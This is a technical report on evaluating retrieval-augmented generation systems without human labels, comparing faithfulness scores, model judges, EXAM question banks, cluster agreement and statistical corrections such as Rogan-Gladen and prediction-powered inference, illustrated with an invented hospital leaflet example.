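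The judge had 8 billion parameters and ran on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The researchers did not compare its scores with human ratings. The study is therefore more a reason for caution about small judges than evidence against the measure. The missing scores could still distort an average, for example if long answers go unscored more often because they contain more statements to check.

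Larger judges have done better. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that Ragas faithfulness scores from GPT-5.1 correlated above 0.77 with each of two experts' scores on 50 answers, although the experts correlated at 0.96 with each other. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge's faithfulness scores had a rank correlation of only 0.59 with human ratings of 100 answers, but the human ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5, which left few differences to detect.

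### What a faithfulness score counts as an error

Tools that report "faithfulness" can measure different things. Ragas penalises any statement that the passages don't support, while a toolkit called DeepEval penalises only statements that contradict them. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a model answering without any passages scored 0.978 on DeepEval's faithfulness measure, while systems with passages scored 0.893 to 0.902. The model without passages scored higher because there was nothing for its answers to contradict.

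Leaving something out is usually not an error under either definition. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, counts a wrong dose as a contradiction but does not count omissions or refusals as unfaithful. A system could raise its faithfulness score by saying very little, so the evaluator should also report a measure of relevance or completeness.

### Misses, false alarms and cost

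A judge can also give a single verdict on the whole answer. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with cheaper "decision models", which return a verdict and a probability but no text. One test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, the human-annotated collection that Sinha also used.

| Judge | Unfaithful answers missed | Faithful answers flagged | Cost of the test | Time per answer |
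|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 2.0 seconds |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 0.3 seconds |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 0.3 seconds |

All three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful answers and its accuracy on unfaithful ones) of about 83%, but they made very different mistakes. Gpt-6-sol flagged far fewer faithful answers than Sinha's distance score, which wrongly flagged 88% of them when set to catch about as many errors.

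The rates s and f are defined for a judge as they are for clusters, with "passes the check" in place of "agrees". On this test, gpt-6-sol had s = 0.71 and f = 0.06, while Perplexity Decider had s = 0.97 and f = 0.32. The gap between s and f was 0.65 for both judges, compared with 0.35 in the invented hospital example, so an accuracy estimate would be less uncertain.

Of the hospital's 2,000 answers, 1,257 are correct. If these rates applied to them, Gpt-6-sol would pass 939 answers, 95% of them correct, compared with 73% of the answers that agree with their source cluster. It would also reject 362 correct answers, but it suits a hospital that wants to find nearly every dangerous answer. Perplexity Decider would pass 1,451 answers, 84% of them correct, and suits a team with little time to review false alarms.

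### EXAM and banks of test questions

The EXAM method asks how many test questions someone could answer using only the system's response. It was designed for broad requests, such as "tell me about looking after a pessary", where a response should cover several facts. Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments*, describe a version with generated questions:

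1. A language model writes about ten test questions for each request. The system under test never sees them.
2. A grading model reads each passage of the response and rates, from 0 to 5, how well it answers each question. If there is an answer key, the grader can extract an answer and compare it with the key instead.
3. The coverage score is the share of questions that at least one passage answers well enough. A second score labels each passage by its best rating on any question, then applies a standard search measure.

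Farzi and Dietz compared the resulting rankings with official ones from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). These are the tau correlations for generated questions:

| Official ranking | Coverage score | Passage labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complex answers, 2019 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Deep learning, 2019 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Deep learning, 2020 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

With questions and answers from school textbooks, the coverage score reached 0.84 on the complex-answer ranking, compared with 0.57 for an earlier version of EXAM. But on the two deep learning rankings, asking the same grading model whether a passage answered the query worked slightly better than EXAM, with tau values of 0.85 and 0.88.

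The test questions helped more with broad topics such as "the integumentary system". On the complex-answer ranking, *EXAM++* (Farzi and Dietz, 2024) reports a tau of up to 0.90 with generated questions and at most 0.59 with direct questioning. The 0.90 is probably optimistic because it is the best of dozens of combinations of questions, thresholds and measures. Lower thresholds gave about 0.81 with the same measure.

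These results are from 2024, and the systems they rank are older. They show that EXAM can detect relevant content, but they don't show that it can detect false statements, because the systems retrieved existing passages. Even for relevance, EXAM judged individual passages poorly. With the textbook questions, its agreement with human assessors had a kappa of only 0.08, which is close to chance. It still ranked the systems well, which is possible because mistakes about single passages can partly cancel out over a large test.

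The amount of grading grows with the number of passages multiplied by the number of questions. Dietz (2024), in *A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems*, graded 11,386 passages in about eight hours on one graphics processor, using tests written by a commercial model. Each passage was checked against roughly ten questions and ten short key facts. The key facts were too easy to match, and the ranking based on them had a tau of 0.45 with the official ranking, compared with 0.81 for the questions at the same threshold. Dietz also warned that answers from GPT-3.5 might score too high because the same model had written the tests.

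Which model writes the questions still matters. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) generates questions with answers for grading long reports. When Claude wrote the questions, the resulting rankings had a tau of 0.73 with those from human-curated questions, but when Llama wrote them, the tau was only 0.32. Coverage scores can also reward length. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.72 between answer length and coverage under fully automatic scoring. Longer answers may contain more, but the score doesn't penalise padding.

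### The three answers under each score

Suppose the EXAM test for pessary cleaning asks how often to take the device out, what kind of soap to use and how long to leave it out. If every model does its job properly, the three answers should get roughly these results:

| Score | Correct answer | Wrong number | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster agreement | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| F1 with the generated reference | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
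| Claims entailed by the source passage | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Ragas faithfulness to the fetched passage | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ragas answer relevance | High | High | Low |
| EXAM, grader's ratings | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| EXAM, answer key and word matching | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Neither version of EXAM distinguishes the wrong number from a correct paraphrase. Without a key, the rating prompt mentions accuracy, but the grading model is given only the question and the response, so "every six weeks" passes as a good answer. With a key, word matching rejects both "every six weeks" and the correct "every seven days", because neither is close enough to the wording "once a week". Farzi and Dietz tried having the grading model compare meanings instead, but this made the rankings worse, probably because it accepted too many answers. A stronger model might well do better.

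The off-topic answer gets a perfect Ragas faithfulness score because its system retrieved a catheter leaflet and reported it accurately. Checking the answer against the source passage catches this error, and so does cluster agreement.

### When the passage or the judge is the problem

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether judges can detect answers that are faithful to a wrong passage. They changed one fact in the passages for each question, such as lowering a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. Three models answered from the altered passages and then judged the answers against the originals. The judges flagged an error 85% of the time when an answer gave only the false fact, and 67% of the time when it gave both the true and false versions.

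A hospital can do the same by giving the judge the source passage instead of the passages the system fetched. This doesn't help if the source passage is out of date. It also penalises correct answers that other leaflets support, such as "A nurse can clean it for you at the clinic". The evaluator can reduce this problem by checking answers against both the source and the fetched passages, then reading the answers that only the fetched passages support.

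An answer may also be correct without using any passage. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports on a contest on scientific questions in which GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores but scored only 0.417 on faithfulness to the passages it cited. A more restricted system scored 0.758 on faithfulness and did worse in the contest. Which system is better depends on the use. A hospital may reasonably object to medical advice it can't trace to a leaflet, even if the advice is right.

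Another concern is that a model may favour its own answers when it acts as the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions, and each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Selvam and Ghosh found no such leniency towards induced errors. On the same answers, judges caught their own model's errors at nearly the same rate as other models' errors, and the difference of 0.5 percentage points could easily be chance. Comparing an answer with a passage probably leaves less room for preference than ranking answers by overall quality. A judge from another developer is still a sensible precaution, particularly for relevance.

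### When clusters are still useful

Cost and running time alone are now weak reasons to prefer clusters. A developer who tries 100 settings on 2,000 questions has 200,000 answers to score. Scoring them would cost about $820 with gpt-6-sol and about $7 with Perplexity Decider, at the rates Liu and colleagues measured. The entailment model would take about 14 hours on the laptop Faujdar and Kadvani used, and embeddings would take about one hour.

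Confidentiality isn't always a reason to rely on clusters either, since a small entailment model can check answers inside the hospital. Clusters make more sense when no such model works well in the leaflets' language, or when even the local check is too slow. When a better check is available, clusters remain useful for grouping its results by subject.

| Situation | Main check | What clusters add |
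|---|---|---|
| A few thousand answers, and the text may leave the hospital | A model judge with the source passage | The subjects where failures concentrate |
| The text must stay on site | A local entailment model | A fallback if no suitable model exists |
| Hundreds of thousands of answers from test runs | A cheap decision model, or clusters if the text can't be sent out | A quick screen for off-topic answers, followed by a judge on the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements |
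| Looking for weak subjects | A claim check, averaged within each cluster | The map itself |
| Broad requests that need several facts | EXAM, plus a check of each claim | A way to spot subjects with no test questions |
| The system searches and the evaluator judges with related models | A judge from another developer | A second opinion, if the embedding model is also unrelated |
| Deciding whether patients may use the system | People reading a sample of answers | Help in choosing a sample that covers every subject |

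## How label-free scores compare with human-labelled benchmarks

Researchers test whether a label-free score can replace human labels by taking a collection that already has labels and scoring the same systems with and without them. Several teams have made this comparison for generated questions, grades from language models, or both. The two rankings of the systems range from almost identical to partly reversed.

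### One set of systems, two benchmarks

Suppose the hospital tests four systems on some patient questions with checked answers. It also calculates each system's agreement rate on generated questions.

| System | Accuracy on the human benchmark | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| W | 80% | 88% |
| X | 72% | 90% |
| Y | 65% | 79% |
| Z | 50% | 74% |

The agreement rate is too high by 16 points on average. Four systems form six pairs, and the two benchmarks put five of them in the same order. Only W and X change places, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Subtracting 16 points from every agreement rate would remove the average gap but not change tau.

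A tau from four or five systems is weak evidence. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orders have a tau of 0.67 or more with any given ranking. A score that ranked the systems at random would therefore do at least this well 17% of the time. With five systems, it would reach 0.8 or more about 4% of the time.

Including very weak systems in a comparison can make label-free and human-labelled benchmarks seem to agree more closely, because any benchmark would put those systems last. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examines a comparison of 75 search systems in which rankings from a model's labels and from human labels had a tau of 0.89. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau was 0.84, so about 8% of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders. One system scored 0.81 with the model's labels and only 0.63 with the human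 ones. Developers normally choose between a few good systems, so the lower correlation is more relevant to them.

Human-labelled benchmarks don't rank systems identically either. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), Voorhees compared rankings based on different people's relevance judgments and found taus from 0.841 to 0.996. She concluded that a tau above 0.9 can be considered reliable, and many search researchers have used that threshold since. It is hard to reach when the questions differ as well as the judges. *GenTREC* (Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues, 2025) found that established TREC collections usually fall short of it when compared with one another. Among the mathematics benchmarks in *Benchmark^2* (2026), the taus ranged from about 0.62 to 0.99.

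Small samples lower the correlation further. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect by ranking the models on a random subset of the human questions and comparing the result with the ranking on the full set. If 100 human questions reach a tau of only 0.8 with the full set, it would be unreasonable to expect a higher tau from 100 generated ones. More questions help, but *STRABLE* (2026) shows mathematically that the remaining disagreement between two large benchmarks depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart, so two almost equal systems can keep changing places long after the rest of the ranking has settled.

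The comparison also depends on what the label-free method replaces. Some studies replace only the human-written questions, and others replace only the human grades. Cluster agreement replaces both, so a good result for generated questions does not guarantee one for label-free grading, or the reverse.

### Search settings and answering models

Van Elburg and colleagues replaced the questions and their reference answers with generated ones. They used two public Wikipedia-based datasets, SQuAD and ASQA, and two private ones from the software company Pegasystems. The private datasets contain real questions that people had asked the company's assistants about sales and a product called Launchpad, with edited versions of the assistants' replies as answers. Each human set had between 94 and 100 questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 more questions with answers for each dataset, and the researchers deliberately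 left these unfiltered.

The basic system gave GPT-4o mini up to five retrieved passages. The first experiment compared it with versions that fetched one passage, ten passages, or ten passages with no minimum similarity. The second kept the search the same and replaced the answering model with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku or a small Llama model. Both experiments scored every system on the human and generated questions with the same automatic measures.

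When the search settings varied, the average tau over the four datasets depended on the measure:

| Measure | What it compares | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Word sequences in the answer and the reference | 0.84 |
| ROUGE | Overlapping words, with more weight on completeness | 0.67 |
| Semantic similarity | Embeddings of the answer and the reference | 0.67 |
| Context precision | Whether a model judge finds the useful passages near the top | 0.08 |

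Context precision did so badly because the generated questions were too easy for the search. The most useful passage usually came first and was enough to answer the question, so every setting scored well. On most of the human-labelled sets, the system that used only one passage did clearly worse than the others. A developer who relied on context precision and the generated questions could have concluded that one passage was enough.

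When the answering model varied, the rankings often disagreed. Some combinations of dataset and measure had fairly high taus, but others were close to zero or negative, with no clear pattern. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, so they allowed fewer different good answers. This would matter more in the second experiment, where the models wrote in different styles, than in the first, where a single model wrote all the answers. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it had written itself.

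The rankings were also inconsistent for faithfulness and answer relevance, which don't use reference answers, so the reference answers can't fully explain the inconsistency. Differences in the questions alone were apparently enough to change which model ranked first.

The tau of 0.84 for search settings is less secure than it looks, because each tau compared only four systems and the researchers did not test for significance. Systems with more retrieved text generally scored higher on both kinds of question, so the agreement mostly reflects one broad trend. The human benchmark also used BLEU and similar measures to grade answers, so the experiment tested whether generated questions can replace human ones, not whether BLEU ranks systems as a person would. The results give a hospital some support for using generated questions to decide how many passages to retrieve, but very little for using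 them to choose a model.

### Questions from real users

Even the ranking of search settings can change when the questions come from real users. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested an assistant for students at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages and documents, and 89 students supplied another 322 before the assistant's launch. Annotators could match only 165 of the students' questions to a source, because the others needed live or personal information or were too vague.

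Kucia and Gawlik measured how often the right source appeared among the first five results:

| Search configuration | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, embeddings only | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 seconds |
| Qdrant, embeddings only | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 seconds |
| Qdrant, embeddings and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 seconds |

Adding keyword search raised the score by almost five points on the generated questions but did not raise it on the students' questions. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, many of which a keyword search could match, while the students' questions averaged 6.8 words and included "Timetable?". Someone who relied on the generated questions would have chosen the slowest configuration with no benefit to students.

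It is safer to say that keyword search lost its advantage than that the ranking was inverted, as Kucia and Gawlik describe it, because the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions. The students' questions were also a crude test, because a quarter of the 165 concerned the academic calendar. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best real configuration. The survey may also have encouraged very short questions.

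Kucia and Gawlik's result is compatible with that of van Elburg and colleagues, who mainly changed how much text the system fetched. Kucia and Gawlik changed the search method, whose success depends much more on how people word their questions.

Scores on generated questions were too high in both studies, but subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for this, because generated questions can also be harder than human ones. The test-set generator *CoverSynth* rewrites draft questions that share too many words with their passages and prompts for some questions that need several passages. On a collection of fictional documents, all 12 search systems found every document needed for 91% of the human questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones.

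The harder questions also separated the systems better. In a repeated test on two collections, the 95% interval for the difference between models was above zero in all 12 comparisons on the generated sets, but in only 4 of 12 on the human sets. The generated sets are therefore more useful for detecting differences, though a difference on unusually hard questions may not matter to people who ask easy ones.

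*EnterpriseRAG* (2026) compares how 13 models answered from conflicting documents in 27 naturally occurring cases and 282 constructed ones. The average score for recognising the conflict was 0.36 on the natural cases and 0.32 on the constructed ones, a difference that could be chance. Faithfulness was 0.83 on the natural cases and 0.68 on the constructed ones. The constructed cases were therefore a reasonable substitute for measuring conflict recognition but much too hard for measuring faithfulness.

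### Grades from a language model

The 2023 TREC deep learning track lets researchers separate the effect of generated queries from the effect of generated relevance labels. Of its 82 search queries, people wrote 51, GPT-4 wrote 18 and the older T5 model wrote 13. Both people and GPT-4 labelled the passages for relevance. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* compares the labels and uses a regression to estimate what affected the systems' scores.

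GPT-4 rated passages as more relevant than human judges did, by an average of 0.28 on a four-point scale, mostly because it labelled fewer passages irrelevant. The regression used two standard search measures, NDCG and MAP, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages rank near the top. With human labels, queries written by GPT-4 raised NDCG by 0.059 and MAP by 0.030. The estimated effect of GPT-4's labels was larger, at 0.207 for NDCG and 0.069 for MAP. The regression also lets the effect of the labels vary with query length and other features, so these last two figures are not simple averages.

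The additional advantage for systems built on GPT models was much smaller. GPT-4's labels raised their MAP by 0.032 more than they raised the MAP of traditional systems. For NDCG the difference was 0.018, which could be due to chance. Systems based on T5 got no additional advantage, and those that combined T5 with GPT models lost 0.027 in MAP.

The systems' relative order was less affected than their absolute scores. Hatem, Mammasse and colleagues (2026), in *STCALIR*, summarise the study's rank correlations as tau values between 0.72 and 0.91. But the study covers only one collection, and its estimate for GPT-4's queries is based on just 18 of them. That estimate is also less certain than its small p-value suggests, because the regression allows for unexplained differences between systems but not between individual queries.

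Results from 2026 are similar. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese dataset, used language models to label the results of 15 search systems. Ranking the systems by the share of relevant results in their first ten gave much the same order as the reference labels did, with taus from 0.79 to 0.87. Hatem and colleagues' method for Arabic legal texts still relies on people to write the questions and to check the ten passages that search models select for each one. On an existing Arabic benchmark, tau with the original human labels was 0.89, and they estimate that the method cuts labelling work by about 99%.

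How closely label-free rankings match human-labelled ones also depends on how many results are scored. Türkmen and colleagues had ChatGPT write documents about known search topics and counted each document as relevant to the topic in its prompt. When they ranked systems by the first 100 results, tau with the human-labelled rankings was 1.0 on one TREC collection and 0.95 on another, but the rankings were very different when they used only the first ten. The top-ten comparison matters more for retrieval-augmented systems, which often pass only five or ten passages to the model.

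All of these studies graded search results. *ragR* (2026) looks at answers instead, comparing scores based on the Ragas measures with human scores in three experiments of 30 questions each. In ten of 12 comparisons, the averages differed by no more than 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual scores were less reliable. In every comparison, the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was at least 1.8 times the mean absolute error, so a few questions must have had much larger errors than the rest. Developers who use these scores to find bad answers could therefore pick the wrong ones, even when the average is accurate.

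### Models that write their own tests

A model can gain more when it both writes and grades the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per translation task, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated all the texts, and each model graded the translations of the texts it had written. Averaged over four languages, each model ranked first on its own benchmark.

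Xu and colleagues also had independent software grade the translations, to separate the effect of the grading from that of the texts. They measured self-bias as the difference between a model's average rank on its own benchmark and its average rank on the others. With this software, Claude's self-bias fell from 0.55 places to 0.09, so most of its advantage came from the grading. GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24, which suggests that the texts suited the model that wrote them. The effect may be smaller in English, where models write more varied text.

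In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured self-bias in mathematics and language understanding by comparing models' results on their own tests with their results on human benchmarks. They divided each model's score by the average score of seven models. On average, this ratio was higher on the model's own test than on the human benchmark, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

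Wrong reference answers caused most of the bias, 67% in mathematics and 80% in language. A model that writes a wrong answer into the key tends to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. The choice of subjects and the style of the questions explained the rest. Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having several models contribute questions, reword one another's work and help correct the answer keys. This raised the average Pearson correlation with the human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

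Cluster agreement avoids the largest of these biases because it uses no reference answers, but the generated questions can still favour the model that wrote them.

Newer models can also rank higher on material they generated themselves. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 models by how well they judge model-generated conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other models mostly kept their order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. A hospital can avoid much of this bias by generating questions with a model that none of the competing systems uses.

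### A closed-book comparison

One of the highest correlations comes from a test without retrieval. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, took passages from 12 public datasets and had models write questions about them. Thirteen models, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, then answered the generated and human questions without seeing the passages. With multiple-choice questions from a mixture of generators, the models' accuracies on the two sets had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.91 and a Pearson correlation of 0.74.

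For questions with open answers, the kind a hospital's patients would ask, the Spearman correlation was only 0.61. The correlation also depended on which model generated the questions. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its multiple-choice questions that almost every model scored near 100%, and the Pearson correlation fell to 0.28. Llama 4 Maverick had also rewritten most of the human questions so that they made sense without their passages, which may have made them more like the generated ones.

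A closed-book test mainly measures what a model can recall and how well it reasons from that. The 13 models ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to large commercial systems, and a stronger model is likely to answer more questions correctly on either set. A retrieval-augmented system is given the leaflet, so nearly any model can repeat "once a week". The ranking then depends more on the search, how the model handles distracting passages, and how often it refuses to answer. The second experiment by van Elburg and colleagues is closer to the hospital's situation, and its rankings agreed much less.

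The distinction can blur if the models learned the documents' content in training. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that retrieval did not significantly improve accuracy on several benchmarks, probably because the models could often answer from memory. Much of a pessary leaflet's content is also on public websites. The hospital can check for this by asking its generated questions with the search switched off. Questions that the model still answers correctly are of little use for evaluating the search.

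### Earlier uses of clusters to judge answers

A few researchers have used the closeness of embeddings to judge answers and compared the results with labels. In *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020) studied DistilBERT, a small language model that answers by selecting a stretch of the passage. At each layer, the model represents each word as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In the last layers, the hidden states of the words in an answer tended to be closer together when the answer was correct.

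Muttenthaler and colleagues used this pattern to predict whether answers were right. They report 91% accuracy on SQuAD and 81% on SubjQA, a set of questions about reviews of hotels, books and other products. They trained the classifier on 700 SQuAD answers and 475 SubjQA answers already marked right or wrong, although they describe the method as needing no labelled data.

The accuracy figures should also be compared with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. The paper's results imply that this baseline would be right about 84% of the time on SQuAD and 73% on SubjQA. On SQuAD, simple features such as the answer's length and its overlap with the question gave an average F1 of 87.2%, and adding the hidden states raised it only to 88.4%. On SubjQA, adding them raised it from 61.9% to 76.4%, so the pattern's usefulness depends heavily on the dataset.

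Muttenthaler and colleagues' method resembles cluster agreement in treating closeness as a sign of correctness, but it measures how close the words of an answer are to each other in the hidden states of the model that produced it. Cluster agreement compares the whole answer with its source passage and doesn't need the hidden states, so it also works with commercial systems that don't reveal them. Because the two methods measure different things, evidence that one works doesn't show that the other does.

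*Every Answer Matters* (2024) describes a procedure more similar to the hospital's. Its score, ProbEval, is for commonsense questions with many acceptable answers. The software embeds a question's gold answers, clusters them, and assigns each of the model's answers to one or more clusters. Because the clusters consist of answers to that question, a match means that the model's answer is similar to a gold answer. In the hospital's procedure, a match may mean only that the answer is about the right device. ProbEval's precision depends on the gold answers, which the hospital doesn't have.

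Answer agreement has had more direct tests. For example, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) found in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* that 60% of the wrong answers on four financial datasets had a consistency of at least 0.8. No published study appears to have made the equivalent comparison for cluster agreement.

### An experiment that would test cluster agreement

The missing test would be fairly simple to run on a collection that has both documents and human-written questions. A research team could build 12 systems by combining three search methods with four answering models, and use a fifth model to write the generated questions. At least one search method should use the same embedding model as the clusters, and at least one a different model, to reveal any errors that the search and the clustering share.

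The team would take 300 human questions, record which passage answers each one, and generate 300 more from the same documents. It would fix the clusters before collecting any answers. People would then grade all 7,200 answers without knowing which system wrote them or which cluster they fell into. At two minutes per answer, this would take 240 hours. Each system would get four scores:

| | Human grades | Cluster agreement |
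|---|---|---|
| Human questions | The standard for comparison | Shows the effect of changing only the grading |
| Generated questions | Shows the effect of changing only the questions | The complete label-free procedure |

If the complete procedure ranked the systems badly, the other two scores would help explain why. A poor ranking from cluster agreement on human-written questions would suggest a problem with the clusters. If human grades on the generated questions also gave a poor ranking, better clusters alone would not solve the problem.

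The 12 systems form 66 pairs, which makes tau more informative than it would be with four or five systems. The team should also calculate tau separately for the search methods, with the answering model fixed, and for the answering models, with the search method fixed. Van Elburg and colleagues got such different results in the two cases that a single tau could hide a failure in one of them. Each of these comparisons would include only three or four systems, so the team would need to average the results and repeat the experiment on other collections.

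Human grades would also give the first direct measurements of s and f, the shares of correct and wrong answers that agree. A system that answers 80% of the 300 human questions correctly leaves 60 wrong answers, so an estimated f of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Pooling the wrong answers of 12 such systems would reduce the margin to about 4 points, or somewhat more because the systems share questions. The experiment could measure the average f well but would detect only large differences between systems. Detecting small differences would require several times as many answers.

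Finally, the team should score the same answers with a model judge that sees the source passage, and calculate the question-only baseline. Cluster agreement could have a respectable tau only because weak systems often fetch text on the wrong subject. A keyword search can estimate the share of each system's answers that come from the right leaflet. If that share ranked the systems at least as well as cluster agreement did, the clusters would add nothing. If f varied widely between answering models, a hospital shouldn't use the agreement rate to choose a model, even if the tau over all 12 systems were high.

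## Using a small labelled sample to correct the score

Grading 7,200 answers is a job for a research team, but a nurse who knows the leaflets could grade 100 in an afternoon. Suppose the hospital draws 100 more questions in the same way as its first 2,000 and puts them to the current system. The nurse marks each answer correct or wrong without seeing its cluster. These are the invented results:

| | Agree | Disagree | Total |
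|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Wrong | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the share of these answers that are correct, which is 63%. Its standard error is √(0.63 × 0.37 / 100), or 0.048, so the 95% interval runs from 53.5% to 72.5%. The agreement rate of 82% is therefore far above the system's accuracy. The 2,000 ungraded answers are worth using only if they make the estimate more precise.

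### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The graded answers supply the two rates that the accuracy formula needs. Of the 63 correct answers, 60 agree, so s = 0.952. Of the 37 wrong ones, 22 agree, so f = 0.595. With the agreement rate from the ungraded answers,

p = (0.820 − 0.595) / (0.952 − 0.595) = 0.63

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In their field, s is the test's sensitivity and 1 − f is its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and give its approximate variance:

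[A(1 − A)/N + p² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Here N is the number of ungraded answers, n₁ is the number of graded answers that are correct, and n₀ is the number that are wrong. The hospital's standard error is 0.099, about twice what it was with the labels alone. Most of the uncertainty comes from f, which is estimated from only 37 wrong answers and has a margin of error of ±16 points.

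Dividing by s − f makes the correction unstable when the two rates are close. A difference of 0.36 multiplies any error in the agreement rate by 2.8, and a difference of 0.1 would multiply it by 10. If the estimate of f is higher than the agreement rate, the corrected accuracy is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which examines whether language models recommend items that exist in a catalogue, had this problem with films. Only three labels were for items outside the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

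A better judge makes the correction much safer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so the difference between s and f was 0.84.

Lee and colleagues also worked out when the corrected score is more precise than one based on the labels alone, assuming unlimited ungraded answers. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers has to be right more than about 85% of the time. Just above that level, the correction helps only if the system's accuracy is close to 50%. None of the seven judges they tried met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

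The correction is most useful when the graded sample has an unrepresentative share of correct answers, for example because someone added wrong ones on purpose. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by varying the share of positive labels in the graded set while keeping it at about 51% in the data to be scored. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007. The paper's own method, which was otherwise more efficient, was off by 0.14 when 30% or 70% of the graded labels were positive.

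### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator can also correct the score without estimating s and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the score on the large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on the labelled set. Among the nurse's 100 answers, cluster agreement wrongly accepts 22 and wrongly rejects 3, so it is too high by 19 points:

p = 0.82 − (0.22 − 0.03) = 0.63

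The method is valid however poor the proxy is, as long as the graded and ungraded answers are random samples of the same kind. Its standard error is

√(Vₑ/n + Vₐ/N)

where n is the number of graded answers, Vₑ is the variance of the proxy's error and Vₐ is the variance of agreement. The error is 1 for 22 answers, −1 for 3 and 0 for the other 75, so Vₑ = 0.25 − 0.19², or 0.214. Vₐ is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148. The standard error is √(0.214/100 + 0.148/2,000), or 0.047, which is barely better than the labels alone. The proxy is wrong about a quarter of the answers, so its average error is almost as hard to estimate as the accuracy itself.

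Giving the proxy less weight works better. The estimate can be written as

p = 0.63 + λ(A − A′)

where A′ is the agreement rate of the graded answers and λ is the weight. A weight of 0 gives the labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. The weight with the smallest variance is

λ = cov / ((1 + n/N) Vₐ)

where cov is the covariance of agreement and correctness. For the hospital this is 0.60 − 0.63 × 0.82, or 0.083. The best weight is then 0.54, and the standard error falls to 0.043. The interval runs from 54.5% to 71.5%, one point narrower at each end.

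Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the Rogan-Gladen estimate fits the same formula with a weight of 1/(s − f), which is 2.8 here. All four weights give 63% for the hospital because A and A′ are both 82%. The last column shows the estimates if the 2,000 ungraded answers had agreed 86% of the time.

| Method | Weight | Standard error | Accuracy if A were 86% |
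|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.048 | 63% |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.54 | 0.043 | 65% |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 1 | 0.047 | 67% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.8 | 0.099 | 74% |

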